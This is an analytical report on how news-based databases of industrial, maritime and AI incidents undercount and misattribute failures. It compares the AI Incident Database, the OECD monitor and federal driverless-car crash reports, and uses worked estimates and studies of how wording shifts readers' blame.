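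The JRC's study of seven databases used two models to estimate the true number of accidents, one similar to this method and the other adapted from the mathematics of chemical reactions. The models predicted an average of 87 accidents a year, 14 of them fatal. The databases together had 59, 12 of them fatal. By these estimates, the databases included 86% of fatal accidents but only 64% of non-fatal ones. The true total was probably higher than 87 if the compilers used the same sources, but may have been lower if they specialised in different countries or industries.

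### Severity and the overlap between lists

The estimate can also go wrong when some accidents are much easier to find than others, as in shipping. *Evaluating differences between maritime accident databases* (Dugan and Utne, 2023) took 6,620 ship accidents that the Coast Guard recorded in US waters from 2014 to 2021 and looked for the same ship and date in two international databases. Owners must report these accidents by law, and some have paid fines for not doing so. IHS, a commercial database, had 4.9% of the accidents. The database of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had 0.4%, and none of those involved a passenger ship.

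The table shows the share of the Coast Guard's accidents that IHS also had.

| Type of accident | Non-serious accidents | In IHS | Serious accidents | In IHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery or hull damage | 4,512 | 1.7% | 67 | 16.4% |
| Collision with another ship | 203 | 3.0% | 72 | 23.6% |
| Hitting a fixed or floating object | 632 | 0% | 159 | 28.3% |
| Fire or explosion | 145 | 10.3% | 39 | 61.5% |
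| Running aground | 721 | 11.2% | 35 | 62.9% |
| Sinking or capsizing | 12 | 0% | 23 | 95.7% |
| All | 6,225 | 2.9% | 395 | 35.7% |

A serious accident was about 12 times as likely as a non-serious one to appear in IHS. For fires and groundings, the ratio was only about six. The overall gap is wider because most non-serious accidents were machinery or hull damage, which IHS rarely included even when it was serious. These figures are inexact, partly because the study's breakdown by severity lists 22 matched sinkings while its breakdown by type lists 16. Some accidents may also have gone unmatched because the databases recorded different dates, and the Coast Guard's records lack some accidents that the other databases have.

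At these rates, capture–recapture can greatly underestimate the number of accidents. Suppose a second database included accidents independently of IHS but at the same rates. Each database would have 141 serious accidents and 180 non-serious ones, or 321 in all. They would share about 50 of the serious accidents but only about 5 of the others. The estimate would be 321 × 321 ÷ 55, or about 1,870, although there were 6,620 accidents. Because both databases are much more likely to include serious accidents than others, they overlap heavily and look much more complete than they are.

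Estimating each group separately solves most of the problem. The serious accidents give 141 × 141 ÷ 50, or about 400, and the others give 180 × 180 ÷ 5, or about 6,500. Both are close to the truth. But the second estimate depends on only five shared cases. With three shared cases it would have been 10,800, and with eight it would have been 4,050. The method is least precise for minor accidents, which are also most often missing from the databases.

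Sorting can't recover accidents that had no chance of coverage. Suppose journalists could have heard about 1,000 accidents but had no way of learning about another 9,000. Those 9,000 add nothing to either list or to the overlap, so the formula still gives 1,000. Adding more lists doesn't help if they all use the news. The coalition's tracker has this problem with pesticides, because the media don't report the vast majority of pesticide exposures. To count those, researchers need a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as records of calls to poison control centres.

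## How reports describe cause and blame

A database could contain every accident and still mislead people about why accidents happen. Editors who work from news have to take the cause and the responsible party from articles that were often written within a day of the event. Newspapers are generally reliable about when and where something happened, but causes are harder to observe. A reporter can learn from a police officer that a man fell off a scaffold, but probably not that his employer had cut the crew from four to three.

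### Injuries at work in Canadian newspapers

In *Dead Today, Gone Tomorrow* (2017), the two researchers who found that Canadian newspapers mostly report deaths sorted English-language articles from 2009 to 2014 into three frames, or standard ways of presenting an injury.

The most common frame is "under investigation", in which a worker has died and the authorities are looking into it. In a 2019 talk, Barnetson said that about 55% of reports took this form and were nearly identical apart from the names. Most didn't name the dead worker, who might appear only as "a 33-year-old carpenter".

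Articles in the "before the courts" frame report charges or fines under safety law. They necessarily address cause, but reduce it to the breach the government prosecuted. "Human tragedy" articles tell the dead worker's life story through relatives and friends, often around the National Day of Mourning in April. They tend to call the death an accident, which suggests nobody could have prevented it.

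Reporters quoted government representatives and emergency workers most often, then employers, and almost never workers or their unions, so stories usually left out the people most likely to know that a machine had been faulty for weeks. Barnetson gives the example of Kelly, who slips on a wet floor. The important question is why the floor was wet. Kelly's boss might have laid off the person who maintained the hoses. In one real article, the employer said that the cause of a death was unknown but that neither equipment nor training was at fault. That leaves worker error as the obvious explanation, although nobody had said so.

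Barnetson and Foster found the same three frames in the 409 reports they studied from western Canada. They conclude that the frames together present injuries as isolated events for which nobody is responsible, "except maybe the worker".

The reporters' reliance on government press releases also affects how they describe injuries. They had to get a story online quickly, and rewriting a release was faster than visiting the site. Barnetson adds that newspapers are employers themselves and don't want to draw attention to employers' power over workers. But time pressure alone could produce the same articles, so the frames are weak evidence for this political explanation.

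The frame analyses show that causes are often missing. They don't show how often a stated cause is wrong, because that would require comparing each article with an inspector's findings. An article that says the cause is under investigation may be accurate on the day it appears, but follow-up stories are rare, so a database built from these articles would lack a cause for more than half its records.

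The causes that reach the database could also be a biased sample. Suppose 20 of 100 deaths result from a breach the government can prosecute, such as a missing guard rail, and 80 from things like understaffing and tight schedules. If newspapers eventually report the cause of half the deaths from breaches and 5% of the others, the database will have 10 breaches and 4 other causes. Breaches would make up 71% of the recorded causes but only 20% of the actual causes, even if all 14 records were correct.

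Studies of AI incidents have similar gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* records one main failure for each of its incidents involving children, so its totals show the most immediate failures but leave out the events that led to them. Its incidents all come through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none includes a child's own account.

### The word "accident"

Many safety researchers dislike the word "accident" because they think it makes an injury sound unavoidable. In *Assessing U.S. Media's Reaction to a Suggested Terminology Shift*, Benny, Hanschu and colleagues (2025) counted how often the word appeared in 3,675 American news reports of farm injuries from 2016 to 2023. They took the reports from AgInjuryNews, left out reprints and follow-ups, and searched the headlines and text for "accident" and related words such as "accidentally".

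| Victims | Reports | Reports with "accident" or a related word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 3,136 | 1,666 | 53% |
| Under-18s only | 436 | 289 | 66% |
| Both | 103 | 48 | 47% |

Such a word appeared in 66% of reports about young victims and 53% of reports about adults, a relative increase of a quarter. The odds were 1.73 times as high for young victims (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.14). Benny and colleagues describe this as a 70% higher likelihood, but that figure is the increase in the odds.

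They suggest that journalists want to spare the parents or grandparents, who would usually be to blame when a child is hurt on a family farm. Small-town newspapers also depend on local readers and advertisers. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test either. Neither fits well with the reports about accidents that injured both adults and children. If reporters used the word to protect families, it should have been common in those reports too, but it was slightly less common than in reports about adults alone.

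The count also does not distinguish between an article that quotes a sheriff calling the death an accident and one whose reporter chose the word. Children's injuries may differ from adults' in ways that affect the wording, such as the machine involved, and the analysis did not account for these differences. The study is good evidence that reporters describe injuries to children differently, but much weaker evidence about why.

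Benny and colleagues also emailed the journalists who wrote 31 recent articles to ask if they would write "incident" instead of "accident". Of the 12 who replied, six agreed, five were neutral and one objected that an unintentional event is an accident whatever people call it.

### Does the wording change whom readers blame?

In *Language Matters*, von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025) gave 1,537 people in Germany one of three randomly assigned versions of a short, invented news story about a driver who killed a pedestrian. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among the pedestrian, the driver and anything else.

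One version copied the usual style of German newspapers, with the headline "Pedestrian hit by car – dead". Another gave the same facts but made the driver the subject of the sentences ("Driver hits pedestrian") and replaced "accident" with "collision". The last version also added that the street had no pedestrian crossing at that point, that drivers there often broke the speed limit, and that five pedestrians had already died in the city that year.

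| Average answer | Usual style | Driver as subject | Driver as subject, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's responsibility | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Driver's responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Other | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who wanted no penalty for the driver | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |

Changing the wording alone reduced the pedestrian's share of responsibility by 4.5 percentage points, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). Changing the wording and adding context reduced it by 15.7 points, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The missing context therefore seems to have mattered more than the grammar.

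The version with context also left out two details that favoured the driver, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of context. The other versions said that the pedestrian was on the road for unknown reasons and that the driver had "overlooked" him. The results still broadly agree with those of an earlier American experiment that von Schneidemesser and Caviola were repeating. The experiment shows that the way a story is written can change how readers assign blame, but it can't show which version brings them closer to the truth, because the crash was fictional and had no correct division of blame.

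Even a small effect could matter a great deal in a database. The average reader held the pedestrian slightly more responsible than the driver when the report used the usual style, and the new wording reversed the order. An editor who agreed with the average reader and could list only one responsible party would record the pedestrian after reading one version and the driver after reading the other, although both described the same crash.

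Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, found a larger effect of wording with a different accident. They told 236 students about a Mrs Smith who started a fire in a restaurant. Some read that she "toppled the candle", others that "the candle toppled". Students who read the first version blamed her more, with an average of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7 compared with 4.01, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also made her pay 36% more in damages, $935 instead of $689. In a later experiment, wording affected blame even when people watched a video of the event.

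The effect may not be so strong in general. In a Croatian follow-up, *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, Posavec used several accidents and found that wording changed blame in only some of them and did not change penalties in any.

These results may also not apply to AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 815 people in the United States read articles about language models, recommendation systems or the dangers of AI. The articles on the two technologies came in a version with humanlike wording, which referred, for example, to how language models "think", and a version without it, which referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. The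 humanlike wording made little or no difference to any of the opinions the researchers measured. The articles about AI's dangers did change people's views, so the experiment could detect a change. But the articles that varied the wording explained the technology in general, and a story about a particular failure might affect readers more.

In stories about AI, who is mentioned may affect blame more than how the system is described. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people held a user less responsible for a harm when the account also included the developer, while their judgement of the AI hardly changed. A news story that omits the developer might therefore lead readers to blame the user more.

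### Getting covered and getting blamed

Blame could distort a database through selection bias, if events with an obvious culprit are more likely to make the news, as Galtung and Ruge argued. It could also cause description bias, if reporters blame the wrong party, such as the person nearest to the accident or the best-known company involved. The evidence for these two biases is quite different.

The studies in Utah and Georgia moderately support the effect of an obvious culprit on coverage, since homicides were far more likely to make the news than suicides or sudden infant deaths. But a homicide also brings police statements and a trial, which could explain the extra coverage. A better test would compare accidents of equal severity with and without an obvious culprit.

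There is good evidence that reports leave out causes further from the accident, and some experimental evidence that this shifts blame onto the people who remain in the story. We know much less about how often reporters blame the wrong person. The Canadian articles mostly blamed nobody. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola cite research finding that two-thirds of crash reports in German newspapers mentioned a vehicle in place of its driver, which leaves out the driver but doesn't blame the pedestrian.

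The idea that well-known companies get blamed for other companies' failures has the least support. Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, and that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in their US-registered sample except Alphabet. But OpenAI has a great many users, which could explain its count without any unfair blame. The counts also depend on how incidents are assigned. Allmendinger and colleagues include the companies that provided and deployed the system, but not the maker of a component such as the underlying language model. A reporter may well name that maker if it is the only company readers have heard of.

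Suppose a famous company and an obscure one each have 100 failures. Newspapers report 10% of the famous company's failures and 2% of the obscure company's, so the database should list 10 for the first and 2 for the second. But the obscure company's product runs on the famous company's model, and reporters attribute one of its two reported failures to the famous company, so the database lists 11 and 1 instead.

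If we knew the inclusion probabilities, we could correct for the unfair coverage by dividing 10 by 0.10 and 2 by 0.02, which gives 100 failures for each company. But the same correction applied to the actual records gives 110 and 50, because one record names the wrong company. The famous company then looks more than twice as bad as its rival, even after a perfect correction for selection bias. To fix that, someone would have to find out what went wrong in each case.

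### Who answers for AI failures?

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that the AIID is weak evidence about technical causes, because news stories rarely contain enough detail. One study they mention identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, behind the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. But that study could draw on official investigations, which most AI incidents never get. Richards and colleagues therefore use the database to study how people and companies respond after a failure, which they think news reports record well.

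They downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. They sorted all the incidents by who was harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. Next they read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged at least one report as a response. Finally they looked for typical kinds of incident, such as Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, and compared the responses.

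The tag was meant for official statements from the developer or deployer. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. One was a Microsoft executive's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. These responses promised improvement but did not explain what the companies had learned or would do differently.

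Some of the other tagged reports included statements that journalists or regulators had requested, and these often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer said that customers could adjust the model.

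The main conclusion is that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. One known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, and the database lists 21 responses from parents, the school, police, lawmakers and others.

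Description bias does less damage to research on how companies avoid blame than to research on causes. A news report is decent evidence of whether the publisher blamed its supplier, even if the supplier was innocent, and a biased account of who was at fault can itself be useful data.

Richards and colleagues note that other researchers have found people usually blame the human operator when an automated vehicle crashes, but that journalists blamed Tesla when its cars hit parked emergency vehicles. They illustrate this with one article whose writer asked why Tesla was allowed to offer an unfinished system. The database has 41 Tesla crashes in which users were harmed, and a count of whom each report blamed would be much stronger evidence. Researchers would still need the crash investigations to judge whether Tesla or the drivers deserved the blame.

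A missing response is also hard to interpret. A frequent AIID contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time, so a company's apology a month later might not be in the database. The finding that organisations get better treatment than individual users has the same weakness, and it rests largely on Microsoft, which wrote a blog post after Tay harmed users but opened an investigation within a month when it harmed an organisation.

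The numbers behind the main conclusion are also small. A third of 48 incidents is 16, when about 22 would be expected if responses were unrelated to whether one known organisation was responsible. A gap that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Among anonymous incidents, there were about 14 when 4 or 5 would be expected, an excess too large to be chance. But nobody could tag an official statement from an unknown developer, so the responses in those cases came from victims, lawmakers and others, and the two percentages partly measure different things.

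Selection bias could produce the same excess, because a public outcry may be what gets an anonymous deepfake into the news. Suppose there are 1,000 anonymous deepfakes and 1,000 failures by known companies, and 20 in each group cause an outcry. Newspapers report all 40, plus 10% of the other company failures, because a famous name is newsworthy, but only 1% of the other deepfakes. The database then contains about 118 company failures, 17% of them with an outcry, and about 30 deepfakes, 67% with an outcry. A researcher would conclude that people respond much more strongly when nobody knows who is responsible, although the true rate was 2% for both.

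## How AI incident databases collect their cases

Few laws require anyone to report an AI failure. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues knew of such laws only in the EU, California and New York, and none of the three requires authorities to publish the reports. The two state laws cover only the most serious events at a few developers, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Most failures therefore reach an AI incident database through the news, if at all.

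### Two failures and six filters

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates is likely to pass the six filters between a failure and a database entry. They say the filters would probably exclude a credit-scoring model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English.

Someone has to notice a harm before anyone can report it. A death in the street is obvious, but a borrower rejected by a biased lending system sees only one refusal, which looks like any other. The bias shows up only when someone compares many applications by postcode, and usually only the lender has the data to do that.

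For a case to enter an AI incident database, someone has to attribute the harm to AI. When a driverless car crashes, police and reporters will suspect the software from the start, whether or not it was at fault. But borrowers who are refused a loan may blame their income or the branch manager, and may not know that the lender uses a model.

The harm also has to leave a record. The crash will leave a police report, data from the car's sensors and the regulator's file. The lender logs its decisions, but the log doesn't show which refusals were mistakes, and the log may disappear when the lender replaces the model.

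The credit case is also unlikely to be disclosed. Police tell reporters about a death within hours, but the lender has good reason to keep quiet, and in the example no borrower can afford to pursue it. Companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with securities filings. A legal duty to report might not help the database, because reports under the EU's AI Act go to the authorities, not the public.

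Next, the database has to capture the story. Dozens of outlets cover the crash, so somebody will find one of their articles. If a regional newspaper did write about the lender, the AIID would still need a volunteer to read the article and submit it. The OECD's monitor would need its news supplier to tag the article with a concept such as "machine learning", which might not happen if the reporter wrote about a "scoring formula".

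Finally, the story has to fit the database's scope. The crash would qualify for both databases. The credit model probably would too, since the OECD counts violations of fundamental rights as harm, but an editor might reject it if the model turned out to be a simple table of points. The boundary is loose in practice. Incident 3 in the AIID is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, although McGregor notes that people disagree about how much technology, rather than human error, was to blame.

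Suppose the credit model has a 5% chance of passing the first filter, and chances of 50%, 40%, 10%, 30% and 90% at the others. Its inclusion probability is then:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,700

Editors control only the last two filters. Even if they captured every published story and rejected none, the probability would still be 0.1%. Requiring lenders to publish every known failure would do more, because raising disclosure from 10% to 100% would multiply the original probability by ten.

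A lawsuit can get a case through several filters at once. If rejected borrowers sued the lender, they would blame the model in a public complaint that reporters could write about. Mengesha and colleagues therefore put bias cases that reach court in a middle group, between the crash and the credit model.

### Volunteers and a news feed

The AIID depends on people who send in links. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. A group of 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of these (84%), an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the rest. Submissions may be even more concentrated than that, since one board member is a leading contributor, according to the AIID. The site has a leaderboard of submitters because McGregor expected volunteers to do more if they got credit.

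According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it. Some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search foreign news. Human editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one.

The database's growth therefore depends on how much time a fairly small group of people has. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a paper by three business students, finds a drop in the AIID's reports in 2022 and attributes it to a limit on data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

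The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. Event Registry, a company that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the majority classification. If an event is first labeled an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, the label changes to hazard. Another model writes the title, summary, country and type of harm from three articles, which the system chooses by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. It also compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether to merge them. The OECD doesn't independently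 verify the articles.

The system adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events.

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Where cases come from | Links from contributors | News feed |
| Who or what selects them | Human editors | Language models |
| Later articles on the same case | Editors can add them to the entry | Likely to become a new entry after four days |
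| Size in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Latest figure | Incident number 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026 |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 16,133 entries on 30 June 2026 and grew by about 22 a day over the next five months. From 10 November, when it had about 18,935 entries, it grew by 27 a day. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July, or 1.6 a day. The OECD's description of its method gives two different figures for new entries a day, "around 10" and "on average 30".

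The OECD adopted its current method in November 2024. It previously sorted news with older machine-learning techniques, and it has been relabelling the entries from that period. Until it finishes, a jump or fall in recorded incidents around November 2024 could come from the change of method.

A third collection, AIAAIC, covers "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". It appears to have grown out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. McGregor cites that list as a forerunner of the AIID. People choose AIAAIC's cases, as they do for the AIID. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases in September 2026, the AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 separate incidents. The AIID had fewer than 1,828 at the time, so AIAAIC probably has more than 1,000 that the AIID lacks.

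### What one entry stands for

A fatal driverless-car crash can make the news four times: when it happens, when the regulator opens an inquiry, when the family sues, and when the company settles. Editors at the AI Incident Database can file all of these stories under one incident number. In the OECD's monitor they could become four entries, while a credit model that never made the news has none.

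Duplicates add to selection bias, because the most newsworthy failures are duplicated most. In the imaginary database near the start of this report, nine of the 11 records were severe. If each severe failure had four entries and each minor one had one, the severe share would rise from 82% to 95%.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found that the effect can be large. For the OECD's monitor, they first limited the search to American cases of death, injury or psychological harm.

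| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD entries that matched | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composite reports | 1 | 3 |

The raw count rose almost tenfold, while the number of individual cases went from one to three. Dividing every year's count by the same number can't correct for this, because there were eight entries per case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025. The much smaller AIID had more individual cases, two in 2024 and six in 2025.

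Allmendinger and colleagues also had to remove a large share of the OECD's entries. They checked whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed, then merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents. The monitor had about 17,629 entries that month. If 63% of those were incidents, as in mid-2026, they kept a little over half of about 11,200 incidents. Some of those they removed were valid but duplicated cases in the AIID or AIAAIC.

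Individual entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* show the mistakes its models make. On 2 December 2026 it had two entries about what seems to be the same cyberattack on Canadian government networks. One of them also included a British safety test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The monitor's explanation for the label described the test as "realized harm", although the network was built for the test.

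The hazards are an even looser collection. They include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. In June 2026 they also included cameras that help lifeguards in German swimming pools spot people in difficulty, on the grounds that the system "could plausibly lead to preventing harm", which is the opposite of a hazard. Adding incidents and hazards together therefore counts these cameras as an AI failure. By December the site had changed its subtitle from "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources" to "automated media discourse monitor", which better describes what the number measures.

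The AIID has fewer duplicates, but its entries vary enormously in how many instances of harm they describe. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate that number for each matching entry. The two entries for 2024 described an estimated two instances in total. The 12 for 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two composite reports, one of them about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Entries rose sixfold and instances at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase is a good measure of how much more often chatbots did harm.

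Even a careful editor can have trouble deciding where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

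A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times. The AIID's editors proposed a category for such repeats called "variants", meaning cases with the same system, the same causes and similar harm as a known incident. TIME cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day, which is far too many for editors to write an entry for each.

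Dates also make it hard to count incidents by year. Of the first 50 incidents that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, 20 happened before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. The count for a given year therefore keeps rising long after the year ends, and the most recent year will look too low next to older ones. Many entries also have no clear starting date. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 matched incidents, and used the date in the database for the rest.

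### What the entries are about

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents from May to July 2026 by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27), political influence operations (25), errors in court filings and other formal records (19), and robots and vehicles (18). Only five were in the group for pricing, employment and other economic harms, where a biased credit model would probably belong. As with the cases from Kosovo, the number of driverless-car incidents partly depends on where Atherton chose to look.

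Chen and colleagues found that robots and self-driving cars were prominent in the AIID from 2015 to 2018, followed by algorithms with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and then by generative AI, which became dominant in 2023. However, their charts count news reports rather than incidents. The AIID has about four reports per incident, and a crash with twenty articles counts twenty times as much as a case with one. They also say that the total number of incidents can't be extrapolated from the database.

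According to TIME, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined since 2023. This may well reflect a real change, because tools for making deepfakes have become cheap and easy to use. But a deepfake of a celebrity is also likely to reach a database, because the victim notices it, immediately blames AI and can get press coverage through a publicist.

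The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the OECD's own entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. The paper presents these as patterns in media coverage, and the data can't support broader claims.

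The databases' choice of news sources also matters. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published from January 2022 to October 2024 by 115 news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model picked out those that described effects of AI and sorted the negative effects by type of risk.

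Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses, were the most common type overall, but they were much less common in Indian and Israeli outlets than in those of the other four countries. Risks from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, got less attention. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks. Volunteers who read different outlets could therefore send the AIID quite different cases from the same country in the same month.

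The study has its own selection problem. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, and they took some of their search terms from AIID articles. The study also covers opinion and prediction, not just actual failures. The differences between countries are still a good reason to distrust a map of AI incidents drawn from English-language news.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of AI incidents involving children, took 1,143 of its 1,331 cases (86%) from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The researchers excluded duplicates and read every case themselves. The most common kinds of harm included psychological harm and harm to children's dignity and to how others see them. In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

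The study concludes that these harms occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance and poor deployment than alongside defects in the AI model. That could be true, and the Spanish case is a clear example, since the app did what its users wanted. But it is much easier for journalists to find out that a pupil misused an app than to find out why a model went wrong, so news reports would favour this conclusion whether or not it is true. The two people who coded each incident also agreed only moderately about the type of failure, and the researchers call those findings provisional.

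### The editors' case for their databases

The AIID's founders wanted to stop companies from repeating one another's mistakes. Before it existed, McGregor writes, anyone looking for past failures had to page through lists of links that individuals kept in online documents. McGregor argues that once someone has collected and shared such cases, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". In McGregor's hypothetical examples, a product manager planning video recommendations for children would find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos, and an engineer working on self-driving cars would learn that a Chinese camera system had accused a woman of jaywalking because her face was on the side of a bus.

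Most of the counting problems matter little for this purpose, because one real case is enough. Having several articles about one incident even helps, because they give different views of a disputed case and contain more of the words someone might search for. Selection bias still matters somewhat, because an engineer building a credit model would find few warnings.

Paeth and colleagues argue instead for recording what is uncertain about an incident. They accept that editors often can't know its cause, its severity or how the system worked, and they regard this uncertainty as unavoidable when the evidence is other people's incomplete reports. One of the AIID's classification schemes, for example, lets experts label known technical causes separately from those that are only likely or possible.

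Labelling incidents this way is sensible, but it helps only if people fill in the labels and readers look at them. In 2024 the scheme covered 188 of more than 750 incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all records had the basic fields, such as the date and the alleged deployer, but the optional classifications were still patchy. A chart of what causes AI failures may therefore describe only the minority of incidents that someone has classified.

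Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, also defend the counts, at least as a minimum. They argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates probably has fewer entries than there were incidents. This is clearly right for self-harm conversations, since there are 77 entries and an estimated 4 million such conversations. The argument is less safe for the failures that the news covers best. If driverless cars killed five people in a year and each death produced four entries, the database would have 20 entries for those five deaths.

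It is hard to establish whether the AIID has prevented any failures. McGregor reported early interest from accounting firms, consultancies and law firms, which is evidence of demand. In August 2026 the AIID published a case study on matching past incidents to companies' planned uses of AI. Yet between May and July 2026 its editors added at least nine entries about invented citations and similar AI errors in court documents, years after the first such cases became famous. The lawyers involved evidently didn't learn from the earlier cases. Other lawyers may have read about those cases and checked their citations, but the database doesn't record mistakes that lawyers avoid.

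## Checking AI incident databases against fuller records

Macmillan and colleagues could measure what the *Evening Standard* left out because the police had their own list of cyclists' deaths. To check an AI incident database this way, researchers need records of failures that don't depend on press coverage. Road crashes come closest to having such records. Since June 2021 the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, has ordered certain companies to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist the driver. IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by insurers, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

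### Driverless cars

The order applies if the driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company must report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

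*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reports 1,493 separate crashes of self-driving vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025, some with a safety driver on board. Of these, 1,437 involved self-driving cars and other light vehicles, and 1,003 of those happened by the end of 2024. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found only 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles in the AIID over a much longer period, from July 2014 to February 2025.

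Nobody seems to have matched the two lists crash by crash, so we can compare only the totals. If all 75 incidents were single crashes on the federal list from before 2025, the AIID would have 7.5% of the 1,003, and that is the most it could have. The real share must be lower, because the 75 include cases from before the order existed and crashes of Teslas, which had a human driver. In 2025 the federal count for driverless cars alone was 1,021, according to Mengesha and colleagues, nearly three times the AIID's 362 incidents for all kinds of AI.

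Most of the missing crashes would make poor news stories. Wiacek found 446 rear-end crashes, and in 97% of them another vehicle ran into the driverless car. In about 60% of all crashes with the system engaged, the driverless car was standing still. Mengesha and colleagues add that the federal reports mainly concern property damage. A dented bumper at a red light, with a human at fault, is minor and ordinary, and gives little reason to blame the machine.

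The 75 incidents that did reach the AIID were heavily covered, with 565 reports between them, or 7.5 each, compared with about four per incident in the whole database. Abraham and colleagues also found that the AIID's busiest periods followed a Tesla death in 2016, an Uber death in 2018 and the Cruise crash of October 2023. None of these involved Waymo, which accounts for 68% of the reports in the federal files, partly because it drives more than any other company. No published breakdown compares the two lists by company or by severity, so we can't say what share of the serious crashes the AIID has.

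### Do the two records rise and fall together?

A database that misses most crashes could still be useful for following trends if it misses the same proportion each month. Abraham and colleagues checked this against the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles there. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to California.

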